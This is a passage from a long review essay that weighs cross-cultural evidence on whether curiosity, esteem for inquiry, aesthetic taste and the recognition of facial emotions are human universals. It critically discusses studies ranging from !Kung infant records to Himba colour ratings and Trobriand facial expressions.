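All of these infants took part at one American university. Better evidence for a shared drive comes from *!Kung Infancy* (Bakeman, Adamson and colleagues, 1990), which analysed records that Melvin Konner made in Botswana between 1969 and 1975. Konner noted what !Kung infants and the people around them did in every five-second interval. The infants began to take a sustained interest in objects at four to six months, and from about eight months they banged objects together or offered them to other people. Western infants follow much the same timetable. From four months on, the !Kung infants were busy with objects in 30% of the intervals, compared with 40% for infants in an earlier study in New Haven, Connecticut. The difference was not statistically significant.

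The !Kung infants explored with very little encouragement. While an infant was busy with an object, other people entertained it, encouraged it or handed it something in only 1.6% of intervals. In New Haven, mothers used objects to stimulate their babies in 4.5% of intervals, though the two studies used different codes and interval lengths. !Kung adults made no toys for babies, but they never stopped a baby from exploring, and they had a phrase for a child who is teaching itself. They responded more when an infant offered somebody an object. Gift exchange is central to !Kung social life, and before babies turn one, their grandmothers start training them to give beads to relatives. The drive to explore seems to develop without much help, while adults pay most attention to the behaviour that matters in their own culture. The study covered only 33 infants of four months or older, and Konner was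 the only observer, so records from more societies would make this conclusion safer.

### Children's questions

In *Children's Questions in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, Gauvain, Munroe and Beebe (2013) examined whether children elsewhere ask "why" as often as small children in rich countries do. They used records from 1978 and 1979 of children aged three and five in four communities: the Garifuna of Belize, the Logoli of Kenya, the Newars of Nepal, and Samoans in American Samoa. An observer had observed each child about 30 times, each time writing down the first thing the child did or said to somebody. They compared these records with the American data in Michelle Chouinard's monograph *Children's questions*, which drew on long transcripts of four children talking at home.

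| | Four non-Western communities | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 96 | 4 |
| Questions seeking information | 269 | over 15,000 |
| Such questions as a share of all utterances | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Share of these questions that asked for an explanation | 4.5% | 24.3% |

The children in the four communities asked for information about as often as the Americans did (10.0% versus 13.3%, not a significant difference). They asked where things were, what people were doing and what other children wanted. But they asked for explanations only 12 times in all, and the Logoli children never did.

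The fivefold gap probably overstates the contrast between Western and other children. The four American children are a very small sample, and critics of the monograph suspected that they represented only the upper and middle classes of rich countries. Gauvain and colleagues themselves cite a 1933 study in which only 8% of young children's questions asked for explanations, and a later one in which the figure was about 7% for children aged two to three. Those samples included younger children, who ask "why" less, but the results suggest that the four Americans were unusual even in the West.

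Gauvain and colleagues think deference to adults explains part of the difference. Most mothers in the four communities told interviewers that children should be obedient and respectful, and a child who asks a parent "why" may seem to be challenging an order. In another study, some Mexican American parents welcomed questions about schoolwork but found questions about family routines defiant. However, deference can't be the whole explanation. The children in the four communities put about three-quarters of their questions to people other than their parents, mostly other children, and only about 5% of those questions were requests for explanations. Perhaps the children didn't expect a playmate to know the answer.

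Children who can watch adults at work may also have less need to ask. The anthropologist Meyer Fortes reported in 1938 that Tallensi adults, in what is now Ghana, hid nothing they did from children, and he was surprised by how rarely the children asked "why". The Logoli children, who asked the fewest questions of any kind, also did the most work. This explanation works best for practical skills, because a child can learn how to plant maize by watching more easily than why the rain has failed.

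Schooling may also matter, because teachers ask for reasons and parents prepare their children for school. In a British study of girls at home and at nursery school, middle-class girls asked for explanations more often than working-class girls, although the two groups were equally good at logical and conceptual thinking. Evidence from the four communities gives little support for a simple effect of schooling. The Samoans and the Garifuna had secondary schools and the Newars had only a primary school, yet Newar children asked seven of the 12 explanatory questions. With so few questions, one talkative child can change the ranking, and three of the Newar children's seven came from a boy who spent his days in his father's shop, where he constantly heard customers asking questions.

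These explanations all concern whom a child may ask, what the child can learn without asking, and whether anyone has shown the child that asking "why" gets an answer. None of them implies that the children were less curious. Asking for information is plausibly universal, but the habit of asking for reasons seems to depend heavily on how adults and other children respond.

### How adults browse Wikipedia

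Zhou, Patankar and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural styles of curiosity in global Wikipedia mobile app readership*, studied 482,760 people who used Wikipedia's mobile app in 14 languages and 50 countries or territories. For each reader, they drew a network of the articles visited and the links between them. They then compared the networks with three styles of curiosity that a philosopher had identified in mostly Western texts from the last two thousand years.

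- The *hunter* looks for specific answers and builds a tight network of closely linked articles. One participant in an earlier laboratory study read about one past queen of England after another.
- The *busybody* collects scattered bits of news and builds a loose network, perhaps going from an actor to a volcano to a recipe.
- The *dancer* leaps between subjects that people usually keep apart and connects them in new ways.

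Hunters and busybodies are two ends of one scale, and most readers fall somewhere between them. In all 14 languages, readers nearer the busybody end tended to read more about culture, and in 12 of the languages, readers nearer the hunter end tended to read more about science and technology. The evidence for dancers is thinner. Zhou and colleagues measured how far each article was in meaning from all the articles the same person had read before, and found that this distance was almost unrelated to the hunter-busybody scale. This shows a second way in which readers differ, but it doesn't show that those who leap furthest are creating anything, since they may just be bored.

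Readers of English Wikipedia in Canada, the United States, Australia and Britain had very similar networks. Differences between languages were larger, partly because some editions of Wikipedia are smaller and have fewer links to follow. Across 74 combinations of country and language, Zhou and colleagues found that looser, more busybody-like networks were more common in countries with more education (a correlation of 0.60), less inequality in education (0.55) and less inequality between men and women (0.66).

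These correlations between averages don't establish that equality frees people to wander. Zhou and colleagues had no information about the education, sex or income of individual readers. They suggest that in unequal countries, Wikipedia's readers may more often be men with a technical education, who would read like hunters wherever they lived. The 74 combinations are also not independent. The same country can appear several times with different languages, and neighbouring countries share a history, so Galton's problem applies here too.

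The sample also can't show how common curiosity is, since everyone in it had chosen to install an encyclopedia on their phone. Most of Wikipedia's readers use its website instead of the app, and the sample leaves out the many people who cannot read or have no internet connection. For privacy, Zhou and colleagues excluded countries on a list that Wikipedia's parent foundation keeps of places where exposure could endanger readers. Mainland China, Russia and Iran are not among the 50 countries studied. The study therefore provides the least evidence about places where inquiry is most likely to be risky.

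### Curiosity as a vice

For more than a thousand years, many educated Europeans considered curiosity a vice. In the *Confessions*, written around 400, Augustine called it the "lust of the eyes" and ranked it with bodily lust and pride. He thought the same disease made people stare at a mangled corpse and investigate secrets of nature that would do them no good. He admitted that he had it too. He no longer went to the circus to watch a dog chase a hare, but passing such a chase in a field could still distract him from serious thoughts, and at home he would catch himself watching a lizard hunt flies.

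Augustine's confession is equally good evidence that people have a drive to inquire and that esteem for it is not shared. He still recommended history and languages to anyone who wanted to understand scripture. Thomas Aquinas later called the approved kind of study *studiositas* and kept *curiositas* for the sinful kind. Both men objected only to knowledge sought from the wrong motive or about the wrong things.

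Curiosity became respectable in the seventeenth century, but scholars disagree about how. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg traced the change to late medieval theologians who stressed God's absolute power. If God could do anything, people could no longer trust that he had arranged the world for their benefit, so they had to investigate it and look after themselves. The historian Peter Harrison, in a 2001 essay, gave religious arguments a more positive role. Francis Bacon, for example, argued that Adam sinned by seeking to judge good and evil for himself, not by studying nature. Bacon therefore considered natural knowledge innocent, provided that people used it for charity. In 1651 Thomas Hobbes called curiosity a "lust of the mind", largely as praise.

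This change was partly in the meaning of the word, because Augustine's *curiositas* already implied that the knowledge was useless. But the activity also became more respected. A naturalist who spent years studying the anatomy of a fly would have struggled to justify the work to Augustine, but by the 1660s could have presented the results to the Royal Society in London. The inherited drive is unlikely to have changed much over the same period, so a society can evidently reverse its opinion of curiosity while its members remain about as curious as before.

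### Learning honoured and restricted

Several other traditions have prized learning and still limited what people could study or whom they could tell. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around the year 200, gives the study of Torah as much weight as a whole list of other good deeds. It also says that anyone who inquires into what is above, below, before and after the world would have been better off unborn. Tang China chose some of its officials by examining them on classical learning, but its law code punished private individuals for keeping astronomical instruments. Emperors claimed to rule with heaven's approval, and a private astronomer might find signs that they had lost it. In twelfth-century Córdoba, Ibn Rushd argued that Islamic law obliges capable people to study philosophy, and that they should keep its difficult conclusions from everyone else.

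Small-scale societies restrict knowledge too. In many Aboriginal Australian communities, only initiated men may know certain stories and designs, and women have secrets of their own. In 1976 Pitjantjatjara men persuaded a court to stop the sale of an anthropologist's book in the Northern Territory because it revealed such secrets. The men guarded this knowledge because they valued it so much, which is almost the opposite of the view that valuable knowledge should be open to all.

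The evidence that people everywhere value free inquiry is much weaker than the evidence that they share a drive to explore. The drive is probably a psychological universal, since !Kung infants begin to take an interest in objects at about the same age as Western infants, and monkeys explore without reward. Free inquiry means that people may investigate whatever they like and tell anyone what they find. Several major traditions rejected it outright, so esteem for it is not universal. We can't tell from these cases how rare that esteem is. Finding out would take a search of the ethnographic record like the one for song, or surveys of what adults think about science and about curious children.

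The broader claim that every society values knowledge of some kind may well be true. But it covers both the Pitjantjatjara men and the anthropologist whose book they stopped, which makes it the sort of general category that Geertz complained about.

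## Beauty in rating experiments

It is easier to test whether people share a taste than whether they share an esteem for inquiry, because researchers can show the same face or landscape to people in different countries and compare their ratings. Such ratings bear mainly on the last of three claims about beauty that writers often confuse:

- Everyone finds some things beautiful.
- Everyone makes or seeks beautiful things.
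- Everyone finds the same things beautiful.

The safest claim is that everyone finds some things beautiful. Brown's list of universals includes aesthetics, and groups as different as British students and Himba herders in Namibia have clear visual preferences that reappear when they rate the same things again. But finding something beautiful takes more than liking it, since someone can like a colour without being moved by it.

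The evidence that people everywhere make or seek beauty is mostly ethnographic. Murdock's list includes bodily adornment and decorative art. Himba women, for example, cover their skin with a reddish ochre paste. Adornment and decorative art are found in every society, but not every member necessarily practices them. Ornaments can also show rank or be meant to ward off spirits, so a decorated object doesn't prove that its maker cared about beauty. How highly people rank beauty also varies. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, cites David Buss's finding that several non-Western cultures give good looks substantially more weight in marriage than Western ones do.

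### Shared and private taste

A simple way to measure how much people agree about beauty is to correlate two judges' ratings of the same faces. But psychologists have more often reported the reliability of the faces' average ratings, which is how closely they would match the averages from another group of judges of the same size. This reliability is usually very high, and many psychologists have concluded that people largely agree about who is attractive.

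Hönekopp points out that reliable average ratings don't show that individual judges share the same taste, because individual differences cancel out when enough judges are averaged. Eighty judges whose ratings correlated at only 0.10 would produce averages with a reliability of 0.90. Two people's ratings of faces typically correlate at between 0.3 and 0.5.

A modest correlation can itself mean either that tastes differ or that people rate carelessly. To separate the two, Hönekopp had judges rate every face twice, a week apart. He measured shared taste by the variance between faces (*S*), and private taste by the variance from departures that a judge repeats in both sessions (*P*). Departures that don't recur count as error. Then

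private share = *P* / (*P* + *S*)

Suppose that half of a large group of judges have Ana's taste, the other half have Ben's, and nobody's ratings change between sessions.

| | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Face 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The overall average is 4, and each face's average is one point away from it, so *S* is 1. Ana and Ben each rate every face one point above or below its average, so *P* is also 1, and the private share is 50%. Everyone's favourite is one of the last two faces, but Ana prefers face 3 and Ben prefers face 4.

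Some judges also rate every face lower than other judges do. They may use the scale differently, or they may like fewer faces, so Hönekopp calculated the private share both with and without counting these differences as private taste.

| Judges | Faces | Correlation between two judges | Private share, ignoring overall harshness | Private share, counting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 white people | 77 white | 0.39–0.40 | 49% | 57% |
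| 31 Asian, Black and white people | 60 Asian, Black and white | 0.31–0.34 | 56% | 65% |
| 100 students | 54 white | 0.42–0.43 | 44% | 57% |

Private taste was therefore about as strong as shared taste. Researchers have since found similar results for other things people look at. According to *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, studies commonly find that private taste explains at least half the variance in aesthetic judgments.

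These percentages depend heavily on which pictures are used. When Hönekopp kept only the faces with middling average ratings, the private share rose to 84%, and when he kept only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 35%. People readily agree that a film star is better looking than most of their neighbours, but they may disagree about which of two film stars is better looking.

### Faces across cultures

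In a meta-analysis published in 2000, Judith Langlois and her colleagues put the reliability of face ratings at 0.90 within cultures and 0.94 across them. In *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty*, Rhodes (2006) counts this agreement and the early age at which preferences appear as evidence against the view that cultures set arbitrary standards of beauty. This seems right for averages, but Hönekopp's criticism applies here too, because two cultures can have nearly identical average tastes while any two individuals agree only modestly.

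His second experiment is more informative about individuals. None of the Asian or Black judges had been born in Germany, where the study took place, and they had lived there for two years on average. The private share was only seven or eight percentage points higher than among the white judges in his first experiment. Judges slightly favoured faces of their own race (3.5 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale). People of different origins apparently disagree about faces only a little more than people of the same origin, at least if they live in the same country and see the same advertisements.

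Much of the disagreement seems to come from personal experience. Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a twin study that estimated that a person's preferences for faces agree with other people's about 50% of the time. Even identical twins disagreed, mostly because of experiences they had not shared.

A shared rule can also lead people in different places to prefer different faces. In 2007, Coren Apicella and her colleagues showed British people and the Hadza of Tanzania faces that a computer had blended from many photographs. The British preferred blended faces to less average ones whether the faces were European or Hadza, but the Hadza did so only for Hadza faces. The Hadza had seen few Europeans, so they may not have known what an average European looks like. If so, both peoples like faces close to the average of those they know, and their ideals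 differ because they know different faces.

### The savanna hypothesis

The ecologist Gordon Orians and the psychologist Judith Heerwagen argued that people have inherited a liking for landscapes like the African savanna, with open grass and scattered trees. According to *The Influence of the Evolutionary Past on the Mind*, early humans in such a place could see predators coming, move about easily and find somewhere to hide. Those drawn to it would have survived more often and passed on the attraction.

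Balling and Falk (1982) made the first direct test of the hypothesis that people innately prefer savanna, in *Development of visual preference for natural environments*. They showed Americans of various ages 20 slides, four each of savanna, desert, rainforest, deciduous forest and coniferous forest, and asked how much they would like to live in or visit such a place. They expected an innate preference to be clearest in children, who have had less time to grow attached to other landscapes. Primary-school children preferred savanna to the other four landscapes. From mid-adolescence onwards, people liked more familiar landscapes just as much. Balling and Falk called this limited support for the hypothesis.

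Children's tastes also change as they grow, which weakens the argument from childhood. In *The gradual development of the preference for natural environments*, Meidenbauer, Stenfors and colleagues (2019) found that children aged 4 to 11 lacked the adult preference for natural over built surroundings. UChicago News reports that the older children's preferences were more like their parents'. Eight-year-olds may therefore have already learned some of their taste in landscapes.

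Falk and Balling (2010) found stronger support in Nigeria. In *Evolutionary Influence on Human Landscape Preference*, they showed photographs of the same five landscapes to people living in the rainforest belt, who overwhelmingly chose savanna as the best place to live. Most of the schoolchildren among them had known only their own landscape, so familiarity can't easily explain the choice. However, Ke-Tsung Han's 2007 study of six landscapes found that people liked tundra and coniferous forest best.

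Photographs of different landscapes also differ in light, weather and plant species. Hägerhäll, Ode Sang and colleagues (2018), in *Do Humans Really Prefer Semi-open Natural Landscapes?*, avoided this problem by generating nine images of one imaginary landscape on a computer, with three levels of hilliness and three densities of vegetation. They showed 140 people all 36 possible pairs and asked where they would rather live. To analyse the choices, they gave each image a strength *π*, so that

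chance of choosing image 1 over image 2 = *π*₁ / (*π*₁ + *π*₂)

People would choose an image three times as strong as another in three-quarters of the comparisons between the two. Each person also picked the image most like the place where they grew up.

| Group | People | Home landscape | Favoured vegetation | Favourite matched childhood landscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jahai (Malaysia) | 17 | mountain rainforest | dense | 53% |
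| Lokono (Suriname) | 25 | edge of savanna and rainforest | dense | 60% |
| Makasae (East Timor) | 15 | town between the coast and a dry plateau | dense | 53% |
| Makalero (East Timor) | 19 | forested mountains | dense | 18% |
| Wayuu (Colombia) | 20 | mostly semi-desert | dense | 15% |
| Landscape architecture students (Sweden) | 21 | farmland and managed forest | medium | 10% |
| Humanities students (Sweden) | 23 | farmland and managed forest | medium | 9% |

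Only the landscape architecture students showed a statistically significant preference for half-open land, and they had studied theories of landscape preference. All five Indigenous groups favoured the densest vegetation, usually on flatter ground. Familiarity may explain this for the Jahai, who consider the forest cool and healthy, but it is unlikely to explain it for the Wayuu, most of whom herd goats in dry country. Hägerhäll and colleagues suggest that the Swedes, who were used to surveys, may have chosen the middle image as a safe compromise.

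The groups were small and differed in more than culture. The Lokono averaged 67 years old and the Swedes about 25, and 15 of the 17 Jahai were men. The images showed one mixture of trees and bushes at different densities, so participants never had to choose between a real savanna and a real rainforest. Because of these limitations, the study does not overturn the Nigerian result.

Even so, the claim that people everywhere prefer half-open land is wrong, since all five Indigenous groups were exceptions. People may still inherit a mild leaning that experience can override, but it would be hard to distinguish from no leaning at all. Most of these studies asked people where they would live, so they may have measured views about shade, water and farming more than a sense of beauty.

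### Colours and curves

Taylor, Clifford and Franklin (2013), in *Color Preferences Are Not Universal*, asked 42 British students and 38 Himba adults to rate 24 colours from 0 to 10. The British students liked blue and disliked yellowish green, as psychologists have often claimed people everywhere do. The Himba gave low ratings to bluish colours and liked vivid reds, oranges, yellows and greens, including yellowish green. Their average ratings from the first and second viewings correlated at 0.92, so they were not answering at random.

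The reasons for liking a colour also seemed to differ. British people liked colours that reminded them of things they liked, such as clear sky. How much they liked the objects they associated with a colour correlated at 0.81 with their own colour ratings, but at only 0.09 with Himba ratings. Vivid yellowish green reminded the Himba of bad water and dry grass, yet it was among their favourite colours. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the Himba may value intense colours because they are scarce in a Himba village.

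*Sex differences in color preferences transcend extreme differences in culture and ecology* notes that the computer screen may have exaggerated the appeal of vivid colours. The study, which included the Yali of Papua, also found clearly different colour preferences between cultures, although women's tastes differed from men's in a similar way across them.

People agree more about curves. In *Preference for Curved Contours Across Cultures*, Gómez-Puerto, Rosselló and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs for 80 milliseconds, one of a curved object and one of an angular object of the same kind. Spanish students chose the curved one 59% of the time, villagers in southern Mexico 55% and townspeople in northern Ghana 58%. The differences between countries were not statistically significant, though the analysis used data from only 48 people. Chimpanzees and gorillas also prefer curves,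 so the preference may be older than our species.

The preference for curved shapes is nevertheless weak. About 17% of the participants chose the angular version more often. Chuquichambi, Vartanian and colleagues (2022), in *How universal is preference for visual curvature?*, combined 61 studies and found an average preference for curves of 0.39 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of something curved would be higher than a random rating of something angular about 61% of the time. The preference also varied with people's expertise and with how long they could look. Chuquichambi and colleagues conclude that it is reliable but not universal.

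Larger surveys have found a similar mixture. For *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025) collected 401,403 ratings from 4,835 people in ten countries. People tended to like squares more than other rectangles, and participants in no country had the special liking for the golden ratio (about 1.6 to 1) that writers on art have long assumed. But only Japanese participants favoured straight lines, which French participants liked least of the lines they saw. Tastes in melody varied the most.

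All of these participants came from an online panel, so they had probably seen many of the same images. The same team's next survey covered 31,288 people in 61 countries and also the Tsimane. In *World Aesthetic Survey (WAS)*, Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2026) report that supposedly universal preferences, such as the one for symmetry, appeared in most industrialised populations but were much weaker or absent among the Tsimane.

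Agreement about smells can also be high when a small-scale society is included. *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* (2026) compared four groups, including the Hadza, and found that their rankings of odours correlated at 0.79 on average. All four ranked fish last. The correlation is again between group averages, so individuals probably agreed less.

### Buildings and paintings

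Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, found that people's tastes in faces and natural landscapes were more alike than their tastes in paintings and architecture. When people judged the images again, they were about equally consistent for all four kinds, so the disagreement about art came from stable individual tastes rather than careless judgments.

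The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) suggests that the features of art and buildings have no clear relevance to most people's lives, so nothing makes their tastes converge. Another possible explanation is that the faces varied more in attractiveness than the paintings varied in quality. Hönekopp's reanalysis implies that this would make people agree more about the faces even if private taste were equally strong for both. However, a later study of films fits the institute's suggestion. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* reports that a model trained on some viewers' beauty ratings predicted other viewers' ratings less well for *Loving Vincent*, an animation in the style of Van Gogh, than for *Home*, a documentary filmed from the air.

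The best-known evidence for a worldwide taste in painting began as a joke. In 1993 the Russian-born artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid hired a polling firm to ask 1,001 Americans what they liked in art, and then commissioned similar polls in about a dozen other countries. They painted a "most wanted" picture for each country. The American one shows a lake, hills, deer and George Washington, and many of the others are also bluish landscapes with water, people and animals. The philosopher Denis Dutton argued in *The Art Instinct* (2009) that this similarity reflects an inherited taste for savanna-like places.

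The polls are weak evidence for that, because respondents answered questions about colours and subjects and never rated the paintings. Komar and Melamid combined the most popular answers, which can produce a picture that hardly anyone wants. If 60% of people like each of five features, and these preferences are unrelated, only about 8% like all five. The artists also chose how to compose each picture, and they were making fun of market research. Even accurate answers could reflect the pictures people had already seen. The critic Arthur Danto suspected that people in many countries had learned from calendars what a painting should look like.

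## Emotions in recognition experiments and field studies

Emotions might vary less between cultures than tastes in art do, because fear and grief are responses to events that matter a great deal to people, while the look of a painting may make little difference to most people's lives. Psychologists have mostly tested for such variation by showing people faces, and they have disagreed for decades about the results.

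### Two theories of emotion

According to basic emotion theory, humans evolved a small number of distinct emotions, each with a typical facial expression. The American psychologist Paul Ekman's best-known list has six: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. The theory allows for a good deal of cultural influence. Ekman coined the term "display rules" for the rules people learn about when, how and to whom they may show their feelings. On this view, a widow who smiles at her guests is hiding a sad expression that would otherwise appear. Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) accept that cultures also differ in their words for emotions and their attitudes to them.

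Constructionists such as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett think people start with feelings more general than anger or sadness, which vary in valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how stirred up the body is), and interpret them with concepts learned from their culture. Someone with a pounding heart may feel anger after an insult but fear on a dark road. Constructionists deny that anger and sadness each have a dedicated mechanism in the brain, and they think people with other concepts might divide up the same feelings differently.

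Basic emotion theory predicts that people will recognise a scowl as anger even if they share no language or culture with the person scowling, while constructionism predicts that they will agree mainly on whether the face looks pleasant and how aroused the person seems.

### Ekman and Friesen among the Fore

Ekman (1993) recalls that he and Carroll Izard, working separately, found high agreement among people in Western and Eastern literate societies about which emotion words fit which facial expressions. But those people could all have learned the expressions from films and magazines. Ekman and Wallace Friesen therefore tested Fore villagers in the New Guinea highlands who had little contact with outsiders.

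The Fore could not read a list of words, so they heard a short story and pointed to the photograph that matched it. Adults chose from three photographs and children from two. In the sadness story, a man's child has died and he feels very sad. Adults picked the smiling face for the happiness story 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the other two photographs, according to Penn State's *Positive Emotions*. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time. Adults also did well with most other emotions, but often failed to tell fear from surprise.

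Ekman also asked Fore villagers to show how their faces would look if friends had come or if their child had just died. American students who saw films of these poses recognised most of the emotions, though not fear or surprise.

### The objection to forced choice

The psychologist James Russell reviewed this research in *Is there universal recognition of emotion from facial expression?* (1994). He objected that the photographs were posed and preselected, and that participants had to choose from a few given answers, which can produce agreement by itself. A person who has never connected scowling with anger can still match the two by ruling out the smile and the pout. When "anger" is left off the list, people may agree just as readily that a scowl shows contempt or frustration.

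The stories used with the Fore made the problem worse, because several of them named the emotion. Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reprints the stories, including the one for fear, in which a man facing a wild pig is "very afraid". The high scores for happiness have another weakness, because the smile was the only clearly pleasant face shown. Anyone who could tell pleasant from unpleasant would have chosen it, as constructionists would also predict.

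Matsumoto and Ekman think later evidence has answered Russell's objection, because people gave comparable answers when they matched faces to stories and when they described faces in their own words. The stories are weak evidence against the objection because they can supply the emotion just as a list does, but the free descriptions are better evidence. Izard found that people still agreed on most emotions when they chose their own words, but his participants came from literate societies.

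Even in literate societies, agreement varies. Barrett notes that Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time. According to Penn State, a 1989 study by Matsumoto and Ekman found that 71% of American participants saw fear in photographs meant to show it, but only 31% of Japanese participants did. About half of the Japanese participants saw surprise.

### Sorting faces without being told the emotions

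Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, asked participants to sort photographs of faces instead of choosing from a list of answers. The participants were 54 Himba herders from Namibia and a group of visitors to a Boston museum. Each person received 36 photographs, in which six African Americans posed five emotions and a neutral face, and sorted them into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same thing. Half of the participants in each country first heard the names of the six categories.

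Without hearing emotion names, the Americans sorted smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces into distinct groups, but mixed up the faces meant to show sadness and disgust. They separated those two when they heard the names. The Himba grouped the smiling faces together, and did the same with the wide-eyed faces and the neutral faces, but they mixed the scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. Hearing the names in their own language changed their sorting only slightly. The Himba averaged 50% and the Americans 67% on a score for keeping together faces meant to show the same emotion.

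The Himba also used fewer emotion words to describe their piles, averaging 0.8 words such as "sadness" or "disgust", compared with 4.5 for Americans. They more often described what the face was doing, such as laughing or looking at something. They may still have seen feeling in the faces, since a person who says that someone is laughing usually knows what that implies.

The results count against the strict claim that people everywhere sort faces into the same six emotions. They are less decisive against the weaker claim that cultures agree more often than they would by chance. Gendron and colleagues could not calculate how much agreement to expect by chance in a free sorting task. They suggest that the Himba may have grouped smiles by their pleasantness and wide eyes by their high arousal, but they had too few kinds of photograph to test this.

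Studies of the Himba disagree about voices in a similar way. In 2010 Disa Sauter and her colleagues concluded that Himba and British listeners could recognise each other's emotional sounds. Gendron's team later had Himba listeners describe such sounds in their own words. *Hearing emotion in voices*, on the website that accompanies Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, reports high agreement only for sounds of amusement, at about 80%, much the same as for Americans.

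### The gasping face as a threat

The Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea live by gardening and fishing. In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) asked 36 Trobriand children and adolescents to point to whichever of six faces matched a named emotion. The participants could also answer that none of the faces matched or that they did not know.

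| Face | Emotion it is supposed to show | Chose it for that emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | happiness | 100% |
| Pout | sadness | 53% |
| Wide-eyed gasp | fear | 39% |
| Wrinkled nose | disgust | 22% |
| Scowl | anger | 6% |

When asked to pick the angry face, 56% of the Trobrianders chose the gasp. To check this result, Crivelli and colleagues showed four faces to another 58 Trobriand adolescents and 58 Spanish adolescents, and asked which person was about to attack. Of the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasp and 16% the scowl. The Spaniards most often chose the scowl (47%).

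Crivelli and colleagues acknowledge that they used only a few still photographs of white people and that adults might have answered differently. But anthropologists have seen similar wide-eyed threats in several small-scale societies, and Maori men make such faces in their posture dances. Crivelli and colleagues think people use facial expressions to influence others, so a pout may be a request for comfort whether or not the person is sad. Their experiment is good evidence that a gasp doesn't signal fear everywhere, but it doesn't show that Trobrianders feel fear any differently or are less anxious to avoid attack.

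### Expressions in six million videos

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020), Cowen, Keltner and their colleagues at Google examined six million online videos from 144 countries instead of asking people about photographs. Raters labelled short clips with emotion words, and a neural network learned from the ratings to recognise 16 expressions, such as awe, triumph and pain. Other networks identified the context, such as a wedding, a practical joke or a firework display.

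The team then calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each context in each of 12 world regions, and correlated these patterns between regions. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, report that the associations were 70% the same. For example, triumph was associated with sport and awe with fireworks. Neighbouring regions were usually more alike than distant ones.

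Yasmin Anwar, writing for the University of California, described the result as people sharing about 70% of the expressions they use in different situations. This is easy to misunderstand because the figure measures how similar the patterns of association are, and these patterns can match even if the expressions are rare. Suppose a triumphant face appeared in 3% of sports videos and 1% of other videos in every region. The regions would match perfectly, even though 97% of sports videos contained no such face.

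Critics doubt that the network measured emotions. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reports that all the raters were English speakers in India and had to choose from a list of emotion words, a method close to the one Russell had criticised. Barrett warned that the network could have learned the raters' beliefs about emotion. Cowen agreed that the videos don't show what anyone was feeling. The same expression at a match might accompany a more pleasant experience in one culture than in another. People who post videos online may also have learned some of their expressions from other videos.

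### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

The English "love" and the Turkish *sevgi* may not cover the same feelings, even though translators treat them as equivalents. Jackson, Watts and colleagues studied such differences in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019) by looking for single words that cover two concepts. In Persian, *ænduh* means both grief and regret, whereas *dard* in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, means both grief and anxiety. Persian speakers may therefore think of grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers may think of it as closer to anxiety.

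The team collected such cases from 2,474 languages and, for each of 20 language families, sorted 24 emotion concepts into clusters that tended to share words. They compared the clusters of two families with an index that works like this:

index = (agreement − chance agreement) / (greatest possible agreement − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means the clusters are identical, and 0 means they are no more alike than expected by chance. Emotions averaged 0.09 and colours 0.35. Counting only the matches that were clearly better than chance raised the averages to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours. Anxiety was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages. Some Austronesian languages use one word for love and pity.

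The clusters still had a common structure. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom shared a word. Valence (how pleasant an emotion is) predicted the clusters best in 13 of the 19 language families that the team could analyse, and arousal did in the other six. This fits constructionism well, but the valence and arousal ratings came from 200 people recruited online, so the analysis assumes that those ratings hold for speakers of all the languages.

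The linguist Asifa Majid raises several doubts in *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity* (2019). Much of the information on small languages comes from word lists, which linguists often collect by asking for translations from a regional common language. Neighbouring languages may look alike partly because the same linguists described them. It is misleading to say that the Persian word *ænduh* joins grief and regret if Persian speakers have one broad concept where English speakers have two. Most importantly, people can feel an emotion the same way even if they talk about it differently.

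### The dispute in 2026

Singh wrote in 2025 that scholars increasingly debate Ekman's theory. Newer findings depend partly on whom researchers study. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) reports that expressions for 12 emotion concepts, including anger, fear and sadness, had matching meanings in six countries, including Ethiopia. But Gendron (2018) concludes that studies of small-scale societies since 2008 have found diversity, and *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports little evidence of universal recognition in Tanzania. People who use the same media agree more about expressions, as they do about music and beauty.

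Another problem for basic emotion theory is that people seldom make the facial expressions it predicts. In Emotion Researcher's *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions*, Russell cites a study in which the expected expression appeared in 27% of cases of joy, 11% of cases of fear and no cases of anger. Display rules, the social norms for showing emotion, might explain why some angry people didn't scowl, but the theory is hard to test if it can explain any missing expression by an unobserved rule.

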